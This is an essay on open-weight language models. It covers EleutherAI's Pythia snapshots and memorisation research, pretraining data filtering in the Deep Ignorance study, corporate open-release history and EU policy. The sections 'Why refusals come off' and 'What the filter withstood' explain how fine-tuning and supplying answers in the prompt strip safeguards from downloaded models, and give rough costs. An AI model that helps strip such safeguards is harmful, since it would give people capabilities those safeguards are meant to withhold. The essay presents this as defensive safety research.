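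Pythia consists of 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Each model processed about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3, in 143,000 steps. The eight models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order.

The team saved 154 snapshots of each model, or 2,464 in all. Each set of 154 includes the untrained model, ten snapshots from the first 512 training steps, and 143 taken 1,000 steps apart. Among the well-known model families that Biderman and colleagues compared, the next highest number was 30 snapshots per model, and BLOOM had eight per model.

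EleutherAI also published a program that reconstructs the training text step by step. Each step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. Anyone with the snapshot from step 5,000 can list the 5.12 million passages the model had processed by then. If the model can do something at step 6,000 that it couldn't do at step 5,000, the cause may be in the roughly one million passages it processed in between.

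The team cared more about making the models comparable than about making them perform well. It used the same design at every size, including a shortcut that researchers generally advised against for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. The models still performed about as well as BLOOM models and Meta's OPT models of similar size. Stability AI provided the computing power for training.

### When does a model memorise a passage?

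Nicholas Carlini's team had shown that EleutherAI's earlier models could reproduce parts of the Pile. Biderman and colleagues wanted to know whether a passage's position in the training order affected how likely a model was to memorise it. Several of them expected models to memorise late passages more often, because there would be less time to combine them with the rest of the training data. If they were right, a developer could protect private text by putting it near the beginning.

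Researchers gave the finished model the first 32 tokens of every training passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 32. They then counted the memorised passages in each batch of training text.

If memorised passages are scattered at random, with an average of two per batch, the share of batches with exactly *n* of them should follow the Poisson formula, 2ⁿe⁻²/*n*!. This gives 14% of batches with none, 27% with one, 27% with two and 18% with three. If the model memorised late passages more often, early batches would tend to have fewer memorised passages and late batches more, and the counts would fit the formula badly.

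The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted extremely well. A passage's position in the training order made very little difference, so moving a private passage would not protect it. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this test on GPT-3, because it requires both the model and its full training text in order.

Another reason Biderman and colleagues suggested putting sensitive text first was that a developer could then test an early snapshot and stop training if the model had already memorised the text. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, and also tried using a smaller model to predict what the largest would memorise. The table compares the two kinds of check, on the usual assumption that training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens.

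| What the developer checks | Cost, as a share of training the 12-billion model | Share of memorised passages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 70-million model | 0.6% | 20% |
| Finished 1.4-billion model | 12% | 55% |
| Finished 6.9-billion model | 58% | 80% |
| Early snapshot of the 12-billion model | 16% | 50% |
| Later snapshot | 58% | 71% |
| Late snapshot | 86% | 92% |

The snapshot figures cover only passages from the first 16% of training, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. Neither check is much help to a developer who has to be sure that a model won't reproduce a patient's medical record. Even after 86% of the training, the developer would miss one memorised passage in twelve.

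Part of the problem was the strict definition of memorisation, under which a model that got 31 of the 32 tokens right had not memorised the passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) instead followed Pythia models token by token. Much of the memorisation it tracked happened before step 20,000, about 14% of the way through training, which made it possible to predict the outcome much earlier. The researchers could correct the earlier finding because the snapshots from 2023 were still available to download.

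Pythia also lets people restart training from a snapshot and change one thing. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On a test of which occupation a pronoun refers to, the retrained models relied less on gender stereotypes, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model began to favour the opposite of the stereotype. Because the rest of the text and its order stayed the same, changing the pronouns almost certainly caused the difference.

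Other groups have since published their own training records. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model that the consortium OpenEuroLLM released on 2 December 2026 with snapshots and logs, though the consortium is still preparing the data from the last phase of training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported in September that the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open training material to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

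### Why refusals come off

In his 2021 essay, Connor Leahy proposed no technical safeguard built into the model. He thought models of GPT-3's size were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

By 2025 it was harder to assume that the best models were too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Nobody had announced a model with close to a quadrillion parameters, the threshold Leahy had set.

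Companies mostly deal with such requests by training a finished model on examples of refusals. They can also run separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave out these programs, so only the training remains.

Refusal training usually changes a model very little. The model learns most of its facts from the text it processes at first, and refusal training adds what earlier researchers called a "wrapper" around them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes safety training in the same way. The facts are still in the weights, so a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. Even fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a safeguard without the user intending it.

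Researchers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, or harder for someone with the weights to remove. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal numbers become scrambled when it processes a forbidden subject. But people could remove the safeguards produced by existing methods within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often sooner.

### Leaving out the biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous facts by filtering its training data. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and Stella Biderman had the original idea. The filter was meant to limit what the finished model could do, whereas LAION had used filters to keep illegal pictures out of a dataset.

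The researchers used WMDP-Bio as a substitute for real weapons knowledge. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless science, such as how viruses carry genes into cells. If filtering could keep a model from learning these facts, it might also keep it from learning more dangerous ones.

The filter had two stages:

1. A program looked for about 6,000 terms that a language model had picked out of scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data. This settled the matter for more than 90% of over 400 million documents.
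2. A small model, trained partly on papers that experts had labelled, judged the documents that remained.

The second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the language model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design as the Pythia model of that size. Each model processed 550 billion tokens, and the models differed only in how their training data was filtered. The stricter filter used only the list of terms and removed about 8% of documents from the main phase of training and 9% from a short final phase. The looser filter added the second stage in the final phase, where it removed about 5%.

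The result was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio would get 46% of the questions right, although random guessing should get 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model never saw the options together and so couldn't compare them.

On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading barely changed, and the paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities. But EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post says the stricter filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam.

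The models lost surprisingly little when the filter removed almost a tenth of the documents. EleutherAI concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. That may be right for most users, but standard tests would probably not detect everything a vaccine researcher had lost. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that the missing text might affect a model in ways their tests didn't cover.

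### What the filter withstood

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers from the same source as the exam questions. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one protected by circuit breaking.

| Attack | Circuit breaking alone | Filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Fails quickly | Holds |
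| Fine-tuning on the biology papers | Fails quickly | Scores rise, but stay below the unfiltered model's |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Mostly holds | Mostly fails |
| Fine-tuning and putting the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the older safeguards, although they did learn some of the biology. EleutherAI calls a safeguard resistant if the model still scores lower after the attack than an unfiltered model would. It doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

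Filtering the training data did much less when the information was in the prompt. The team used another language model to write 1,000 biology questions, then asked each one with and without a summary of the paper that answered it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it.

This matters more as people connect models to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues replied that someone who can find the right page can read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but the argument is less convincing when the person can't understand the page or needs help combining information from many pages.

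Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied summaries. But no combination of defences withstood attackers who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the summaries.

### Is that enough?

The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour for each chip. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that 10,000 steps is not very many and that anyone able to run the first hundred could easily run more.

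They thought the main obstacle would be finding suitable text. The WMDP team had reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But if one person assembles such a collection and shares it, the next attacker has to pay only for the computing.

The team did not publish the documents it had removed, a notable precaution for an institute that had publicly released the entire Pile. An attacker would need a collection of such documents for fine-tuning.

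Filtering therefore offers little protection against a government that can hire biologists and build its own model. EleutherAI now hopes to hinder people with less money and expertise, whom Leahy had mostly left out of his argument. The institute's position is more modest and easier to test than it was in 2021, when it expected the danger from its release to be negligible.

### Facts and behaviour

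Filtering training data seems to work for specialised facts but not for bad behaviour in general. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Those models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspected that a model needs precise information from a small number of documents to answer a virology question, but can be abusive without any special knowledge.

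If that is right, filtering would not have prevented GPT-4chan, since a model needs few facts to imitate hateful posts. It would also do little against a service like WormGPT, since a fraudulent email to an accounts department looks much like an ordinary one.

O'Brien's team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the scientific papers with errors, then added the results to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers thought the false papers might have taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

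Other researchers have added documents to training data to encourage good behaviour. Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a funding proposal, summarises several such studies from 2026. In these studies, the models became safer and lost little of their ability, but the effect depended on when the developers added the documents, and later training could weaken it.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

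O'Brien's models were small, processed only text, and were not trained as chatbots. They were also weaker than other open models of their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one scored above 50% on the original exam. A larger model might learn the same facts from the few documents that a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues left the effect of size to future research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists training data curation among the field's unsolved problems.

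The best evidence on size so far comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance fell on viral proteins but not on other proteins, and the larger models tended to be more strongly affected.

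That is encouraging, since filtering would be of little use if it stopped working on larger models. But the largest of these models had less than half as many parameters as O'Brien's, and results from protein models may not hold for models trained on text.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a way to strengthen the filter. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text easier to predict. They occasionally adjusted the weights in the opposite direction for text on a forbidden subject, making the model worse at predicting it. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a billion-parameter model to catch up with an unfiltered one, an attacker had to train it on more than 20 times as much medical text as was needed after filtering alone. The method also interfered less with other knowledge as the models got larger, but a billion parameters is still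 very small.

AE Studio, a company working with Anthropic researchers, has tested a modular training method called GRAM. Its chief executive said the released model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. He was promoting his company's work, but the idea is worth testing independently.

No public experiment seems to have compared filtered and unfiltered language models near the size of the best open ones. Training a GPT-3-sized model on as much text as O'Brien's team used would take about 25 times as much computing as training one of theirs, and a fair comparison needs at least two models. Companies could afford this, but EleutherAI argued that competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data.

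Others are similarly cautious about the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering shows promise for open-weight models, but warns that it can be expensive, make mistakes and lower the quality of the data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists it among the methods that need more research. Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) after releasing two open-weight models called Inkling. It calls the removal of dangerous knowledge "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks for filters that can find hazardous text without discarding large amounts of ordinary science.

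FAR.AI, which tested Inkling for chemical, biological and cyber risks before its release, runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with EleutherAI. The programme aims to make open-weight models safer during their initial training, and does not seem to have published any results yet. EleutherAI also accepts people without research experience into its *Summer of Open AI Research*, whose 2026 projects include one on detecting when an open-weight model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason.

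## How far companies adopted the collectives' practices

EleutherAI could stop building large models because companies had started giving theirs away. The collectives may not have caused this change. EleutherAI published the GPT-Neo weights nearly two years before Meta announced its first LLaMA model, but Meta had its own reasons for giving its models away and might have done so even if EleutherAI had never existed.

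The evidence of influence comes in three grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. Documented reuse: a company states that it used a collective's data, software or licence.
2. Stated reasons: a company explains why it released a model, although it may choose the explanation that sounds best.
3. Order in time: a company did something after a collective had done it, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

Documented reuse is good evidence that a company found a collective's work useful, but the company may still reject the collective's views on publishing. AI21 Labs, for example, trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile but kept the model's weights private.

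### Data, code and a licence

Meta used the Pile twice, including in 2022, when it trained OPT, a family of language models meant to match GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they took text from eight of the Pile's 22 sources, including patents, film subtitles and Wikipedia. They dropped sources that made training less stable in tests on a smaller model or were "otherwise deemed unsuitable". They also found the Pile full of duplicates and advised other users to remove them.

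Meta trained the first LLaMA partly on Books3, the Pile's collection of pirated books. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Books3 and Project Gutenberg together supplied 4.5% of the training text, and that the training run went through them about twice. Meta also borrowed rotary embeddings, which help a model track how far apart words are. The paper cites "GPTNeo" as the inspiration, though other researchers had invented the method.

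Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* explains that the developers trained the image generator on LAION-Aesthetics, a part of LAION-5B selected by a program that had learned what people find beautiful from ratings by the generator's early testers. Stability AI used 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips for the training, so it could probably have afforded to collect its own pictures, but LAION's dataset made that unnecessary.

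Other developers reused BigScience's licence. *GPT-SW3* (2023) describes how the developers of a family of models for the Nordic languages first checked applications by hand and gave the weights to Nordic researchers under a slightly modified version of the licence. After collecting the researchers' feedback, the developers dropped BigScience's restrictions and published the weights for everyone under a modified Apache licence, which allows commercial use.

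### A standard way to test models

EleutherAI probably influenced how developers test models more than how they release them. Its Evaluation Harness is a program that runs the same tests on different models under the same conditions.

To test a model on a multiple-choice question, a program can calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and pick the most probable. But every extra word lowers an answer's probability, so a short wrong answer can score higher than a long correct one. Testers can correct for this by taking the answer's length into account. Touvron and colleagues used EleutherAI's version of this correction for most of LLaMA's multiple-choice tests.

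The format of the question can matter even more. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-NeoX-20B on easy science questions. It scored 72.4% when the program compared the text of the answers, but 26.5% when the model had to choose a letter from a list of options, where guessing would get about 25%. If the lettered format had been standard in 2022, the team might have concluded that the Pile, the model's training data, was "garbage" and wasted months trying to fix it.

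According to Biderman and colleagues, naming the version of the harness along with a score has become a de facto reporting standard. BigScience built a tool that tests a model on the same question in many wordings, and EleutherAI later added it to the harness. Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models also relied on the harness. Some developers fine-tuned their models to fit the leaderboard's format, down to the separators in a particular version, which improved their scores without making the models better.

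EleutherAI's influence on testing was also limited. When people disagree about how to run a test, EleutherAI gives the methods of companies that train models priority over its own preferences in the harness, partly because Biderman and colleagues found those companies harder to influence. Meta followed EleutherAI's scoring method for LLaMA, but five months later it tested Llama 2 with its own internal software.

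### OPT and its logbook

Meta released OPT in May 2022. Anyone could download the models with up to 66 billion parameters, but only researchers who applied could get the 175-billion-parameter model, and its licence prohibited commercial use.

Meta also published its training code and a logbook of what went wrong. Over two months, the team restarted the training by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. Companies usually leave such problems out of their papers, although anyone planning a similar project would want to know about them.

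Zhang and colleagues gave reasons much like Connor Leahy's. They argued that researchers could study the harms of large models only if they had access to them, and that sharing one model would spare other groups the energy needed to train their own. They mentioned EleutherAI and BigScience as exceptions in a field where most large models were private. But they said they disclosed so much because of recommendations from the Partnership on AI and the US standards agency NIST.

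BigScience was already publishing live measurements from BLOOM's training, and Meta's paper links to them. Meta's researchers therefore knew about the practice, but the only sign that it inspired the logbook is that BigScience did it first.

Meta rejected EleutherAI's view that everybody should have the largest model. It considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment", and it had some reason to. OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text, and the team had added no safeguards because it wanted a faithful replication. Meta gave the public the smaller models but held back the largest, which looked more like how OpenAI released GPT-2 than how EleutherAI released GPT-J. Meta also did not publish its finished collection of training text, whereas EleutherAI had published the Pile.

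### Stable Diffusion in two steps

Stability AI came much closer to the collectives' practice. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that the company offered Stable Diffusion to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and to everyone on 22 August, a wait of twelve days compared with the nine months OpenAI had spent releasing GPT-2. More than 10,000 people had already tested the generator, making 1.7 million pictures a day, but twelve days is still very little time to study how strangers might misuse the weights.

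The public version of Stable Diffusion needed only about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on many home computers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two precautions, the adapted BigScience licence and a filter that removed unwanted images by default and that users could easily adjust. Anyone running their own copy could also switch the filter off. LAION had taken a similar approach when it tagged pornographic images and let users decide whether to exclude them.

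Stability AI adopted public weights, public data and the restrictions on use, but ignored LAION's advice to use LAION-5B only for academic research.

The launch announcement for Stable Diffusion credits both EleutherAI and LAION and includes enthusiastic statements from Stella Biderman and LAION's Christoph Schuhmann. This is strong evidence of the collectives' influence, but Stability AI was supporting both groups at the time, so Stable Diffusion was probably more a joint project than a case of the collectives persuading an outside company. Stability AI also had a business reason for the release, because it sold access to a hosted version called DreamStudio and free weights were good publicity.

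### LLaMA leaks, and Meta opens Llama 2

Meta became more cautious with LLaMA in February 2023. The models had 7 to 65 billion parameters, and researchers had to apply for access to even the smallest. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said Meta would decide on applications case by case and forbid commercial use "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

LLaMA was also much better than the collectives' models. Touvron and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version, which could run on a single chip, beat GPT-3 on most tests. They listed GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM among the few earlier models trained on public data, but said none could compete with the best private ones.

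Meta stressed in its paper that LLaMA used only publicly available data, which made it "compatible with open-sourcing", and listed the sources and how much each contributed. Disclosing this was part of the collectives' practice, but Meta refused to do what they cared about most, which was to make the weights available to anyone who wanted them.

The restriction lasted about a week before a single leak defeated it, which can also happen to a staged release. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a 4chan user had posted a file for downloading LLaMA. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also asked GitHub to take down a copy, and Hugging Face's chief executive warned people not to upload the weights.

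Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023 (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). Anyone who accepted the terms could get versions with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, including ones trained to chat. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it lacked enough time for red teaming, in which people try to make a model produce unwanted output.

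Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama 2* that open releases, "when done safely", would benefit society overall. They expected public models to spread expertise and help small businesses, and pointed out that other companies would not have to pay for the same training again. They cited Rowan Zellers, who had led the Grover project in 2019, for the argument about expertise.

The evidence that the leak changed Meta's mind is mostly that the leak came first, and Meta gave other reasons for its decision. The leak may still have played a part, because by July anyone determined to get the first LLaMA could find it, so restricting the next one would have protected less.

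Meta released the weights of Llama 2 publicly but became more secretive about the training data, which the paper describes only as "a new mix of publicly available data". Meta also restricted how people could use the model, and the Open Source Initiative objected that the restrictions meant it was not open source, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*.

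### Public weights, private data

| Release | Who could get the weights | What the company disclosed about the data |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, May 2022 | Anyone for most sizes; approved researchers for the largest | Its sources |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Anyone | A named part of LAION-5B, with public links |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved researchers | Its sources and their shares |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone who accepted Meta's terms | Almost nothing |

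EleutherAI had treated the weights and the training data as parts of the same release, but companies published weights without the data. Releasing weights attracts users, whereas a list of training texts mainly helps competitors and, since the lawsuits over Books3, potential plaintiffs.

Companies continued to call the resulting models "open", so the Open Source Initiative published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* describes the definition as an attempt to give the term a clear meaning when many models were supposedly open. To meet the definition, a developer must share the weights and code, and describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish data that it has no right to share.

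The Initiative tested the definition on existing models, including some from the collectives. Pythia passed and Llama 2 failed. BLOOM would probably have passed with a licence that did not restrict how the model could be used. Pythia helped to show that a developer could meet the standard, although it was much smaller than the models companies were releasing.

Most developers still don't meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for. Mozilla lists the ten points of the Initiative's older definition for software, which do not mention training data. The data requirement comes from the 2024 definition, but this does not change the finding.

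Companies look more open when judged by their models' licences. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report had a licence the Initiative had approved. But a developer can release the weights under such a licence and keep the training data secret.

There are exceptions. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture by a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, names four current families of fully open models:

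- Pythia, from EleutherAI
- OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI
- SmolLM, from Hugging Face
- Marin, from a community project and the organisation Open Athena.

Mozilla adds a national model that a Swiss consortium trained on public supercomputers. Lambert also counts BLOOM, though BigScience shared only part of BLOOM's training text. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models.

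OLMo is the closest to Pythia. *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 snapshots saved 1,000 steps apart, the full training text, and tools for seeing which text the model processed at each step. EleutherAI had released the same kinds of material for Pythia ten months earlier. The resemblance is so specific that OLMo probably followed Pythia's example, though the order of the releases alone doesn't prove it.

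Most of these developers are non-profits or depend on public money. Hugging Face and Nvidia are companies, but both benefit when other people build models.

### Would companies have published weights anyway?

Publishing weights was also common among AI researchers before GPT-2, and before the collectives existed. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that Meta and Salesforce had already released large language models. EleutherAI and BigScience can take some credit for continuing the practice with models of a size that most companies were ceasing to release, but Meta did not need them to introduce the idea.

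Meta had commercial reasons to release its models. Mark Zuckerberg has said that releasing models "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue because Meta doesn't make its money by selling AI. He also called Apple's control over its platform a major reason for favouring open source. Lambert describes the general strategy as lowering the price of things that go with your product. If good models are free, Meta can spend less on other companies' models and still earn money from advertising.

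Meta's later behaviour fits this explanation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company had mixed open and closed models over the previous year. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models for laptops, and promised to release the weights of its best available model, Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's.

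In its mission statement, EleutherAI makes almost the same argument about a handful of companies. But the argument is common, and it suits Meta. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so it had less to lose by giving them away.

Google was similarly practical. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) found that it kept its largest models closed and published smaller ones.

Chinese developers had different incentives. UC Today, a technology news site, cites a State Council directive that promotes open weights as a way to win users abroad and depend less on American technology. Releasing weights is an obvious way for a company that foreigners don't know or trust to get its model adopted, because they can run it on their own computers. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads to Llama's 476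 million. By August, Chinese companies had built seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

Falling training costs also helped, because companies find it easier to give away a model that is cheap to make. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model took about a quarter as much compute to train as GPT-3 and usually performed better. But OpenAI and Google benefited from the same savings and kept their best models closed, so cost alone cannot explain why Meta published. Meta also gave away the largest Llama 2 model, even though it took about 2.7 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, which OpenAI had refused to release.

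The commercial explanation is the most convincing because it also predicts what companies would keep private. Most published only their weights, as a company looking for users would. If they had adopted EleutherAI's views, they would also have published their data, or at least described it properly. This evidence is less decisive because the fear of lawsuits could deter even a company that sincerely wanted to share everything.

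### How far behind are open models now?

The first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download came out in 2022, 25 months after GPT-3. Companies now release downloadable equivalents of closed models within a few months.

| Date in 2026 | Measurement | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| June | Average over 18 tests | Just under 5 months |
| September | Epoch AI's index of abilities | About 4 months |
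| September | Length of tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 93 days |
| 3 December | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

The December figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Mozilla reported both September figures.

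*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), the source of the June figure, warns against extrapolation despite its title. On one popular index, the gap had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December. But the average gap across 18 tests had hardly changed. On that date, the best open model was still three months behind.

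Mozilla calculated the task-length figure from data collected by METR, an organisation that estimates the longest tasks an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. For closed models, this length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage a task of about seven hours.

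The gap also depends on the kind of work. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, came first in blind votes on code for websites. On professional work graded by experts, it scored 92 Elo points below Anthropic's Fable 5. On the standard Elo scale, that means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) cautioned against using one set of tests for every period, because people design tests around what models can do at the time. They thought practical use had changed more than the scores. In their view, hardly anyone had done valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for.

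### Why volunteers no longer train them

None of the leading open models comes from a volunteer collective. The main obstacle is computing. The chips that EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B would have taken much longer to train Meta's models:

| Model | Hours on one A100 chip | Time on EleutherAI's 96 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 176,000 | 76 days |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | About 1 million | About 15 months |
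| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 1.7 million | About 2 years |
| All the Llama 2 models | 3.3 million | Almost 4 years |

These models are more than three years old. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training a model cost about $100 million, far more than EleutherAI could afford. A donor might lend a collective some spare chips, but is unlikely to lend it thousands of the newest ones for months.

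Large training runs also need constant attention. Meta's staff repeatedly had to diagnose faulty machines and restart OPT's training, which is hard to organise among people with other jobs. Touvron and colleagues noted that turning a finished language model into a useful assistant could require a lot of computing and many human judgements of the model's answers. Rating thousands of answers is boring, and Leahy had found it difficult to get boring work done without paying people.

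There is also no obvious way to earn the money back. Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Meta can cover the cost from advertising, and a Chinese company may have state support or hope to sell related services, but EleutherAI has none of these options.

Volunteers also have less reason to try. In 2020 they could offer a kind of model that nobody else was giving away, but another set of weights would now add little unless it came with the training data. The Swiss consortium published its data, weights and training code. Like BigScience, it relied on a public supercomputer.

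## The collectives in the policy debate over open weights

LAION wanted a far larger public supercomputer than the one BigScience had used. It petitioned governments for one on 29 March 2023, a week after the open letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) instead proposed an international centre, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, with at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. Researchers would use it to develop open models of GPT-4's class, and elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.

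EleutherAI took 76 days to train GPT-NeoX-20B. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of the same chips could have trained it in under two hours. The petition therefore addressed the lack of computing power, the main reason volunteers could no longer compete with companies, though taxpayers would have had to pay for it.

Schuhmann and colleagues called a pause "understandable but untenable", because companies and governments would carry on in secret while public researchers fell behind. They wanted the centre to have safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, for high-risk work. But they also wanted powerful models to be open, and they didn't explain who would decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

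The petition collected 3,627 signatures. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as failed and never submitted by the organiser, but also gives 1 June 2023 as the submission date. CFG, a think tank, has since designed its own version of the idea, a European "CERN for AI" that would cost at least €30 billion. Its member countries would keep control and protect sensitive technology, which differs greatly from LAION's plan.

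### What the groups asked of the EU

The European Union was writing its AI Act at the time. The European Commission's first draft regulated high-risk uses of AI, so it didn't cover a model in a public repository unless someone built it into a high-risk product. The Council, which represents national governments, then added rules for general-purpose AI, including open-source software. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) criticized both texts for not treating open-source AI as a separate category.

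LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, dated 28 April 2023, asked for rules that open-source developers could realistically follow, with exemptions from those meant for commercial services like ChatGPT. It asked for stricter rules only where the risk was greater. It also repeated LAION's call for public supercomputers, where researchers could test the riskiest systems under tight security. Its supporters included Robin Rombach, who had helped develop Stable Diffusion, and a German industry association with more than 400 member companies.

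The Parliament adopted its own version in June. It exempted many open-source components, but not foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Article 28b gave everyone who released one a list of new duties. In July, EleutherAI and LAION joined Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and Open Future in a detailed reply, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The six organisations objected to four of the duties:

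- Developers would need a quality management system, which usually requires a definite product and staff who know the law.
- They would have to involve independent experts, which might mean paying for auditors.
- They would have to record energy use, although the owner of the computers has that information.
- They would have to keep documentation for ten years, although a volunteer group may not last that long. EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years without being a legal entity.

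EleutherAI had its own objection, which concerned Pythia, a family of models it had released with snapshots from training. It said the Parliament's text would treat more than 5,000 snapshots and variants as separate models, each with its own tests and paperwork. The main collection has 2,464 snapshots, so EleutherAI was presumably counting other versions too. Even half that number would have made the project impossible for a small institute. EleutherAI promised to comply with the final law as well as it could and to publish the cost of compliance.

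These practical objections are more convincing than the groups' broader claim that open models need fewer paid audits because anyone can examine them. LAION-5B was just as open, but it took almost 21 months for the abuse images in it to become known.

### What they got

The final Act, which became law in 2024, gave the groups a good deal of what they wanted:

| Request | What the Act does |
|---|---|
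| Define "AI component" | Lists examples in an explanatory passage, but has no binding definition |
| Don't regulate people for sharing components in public repositories | Exempts most open-source systems and tools, but keeps some duties for general-purpose models |
| Create an AI Office that works with open-source developers | Creates the office |
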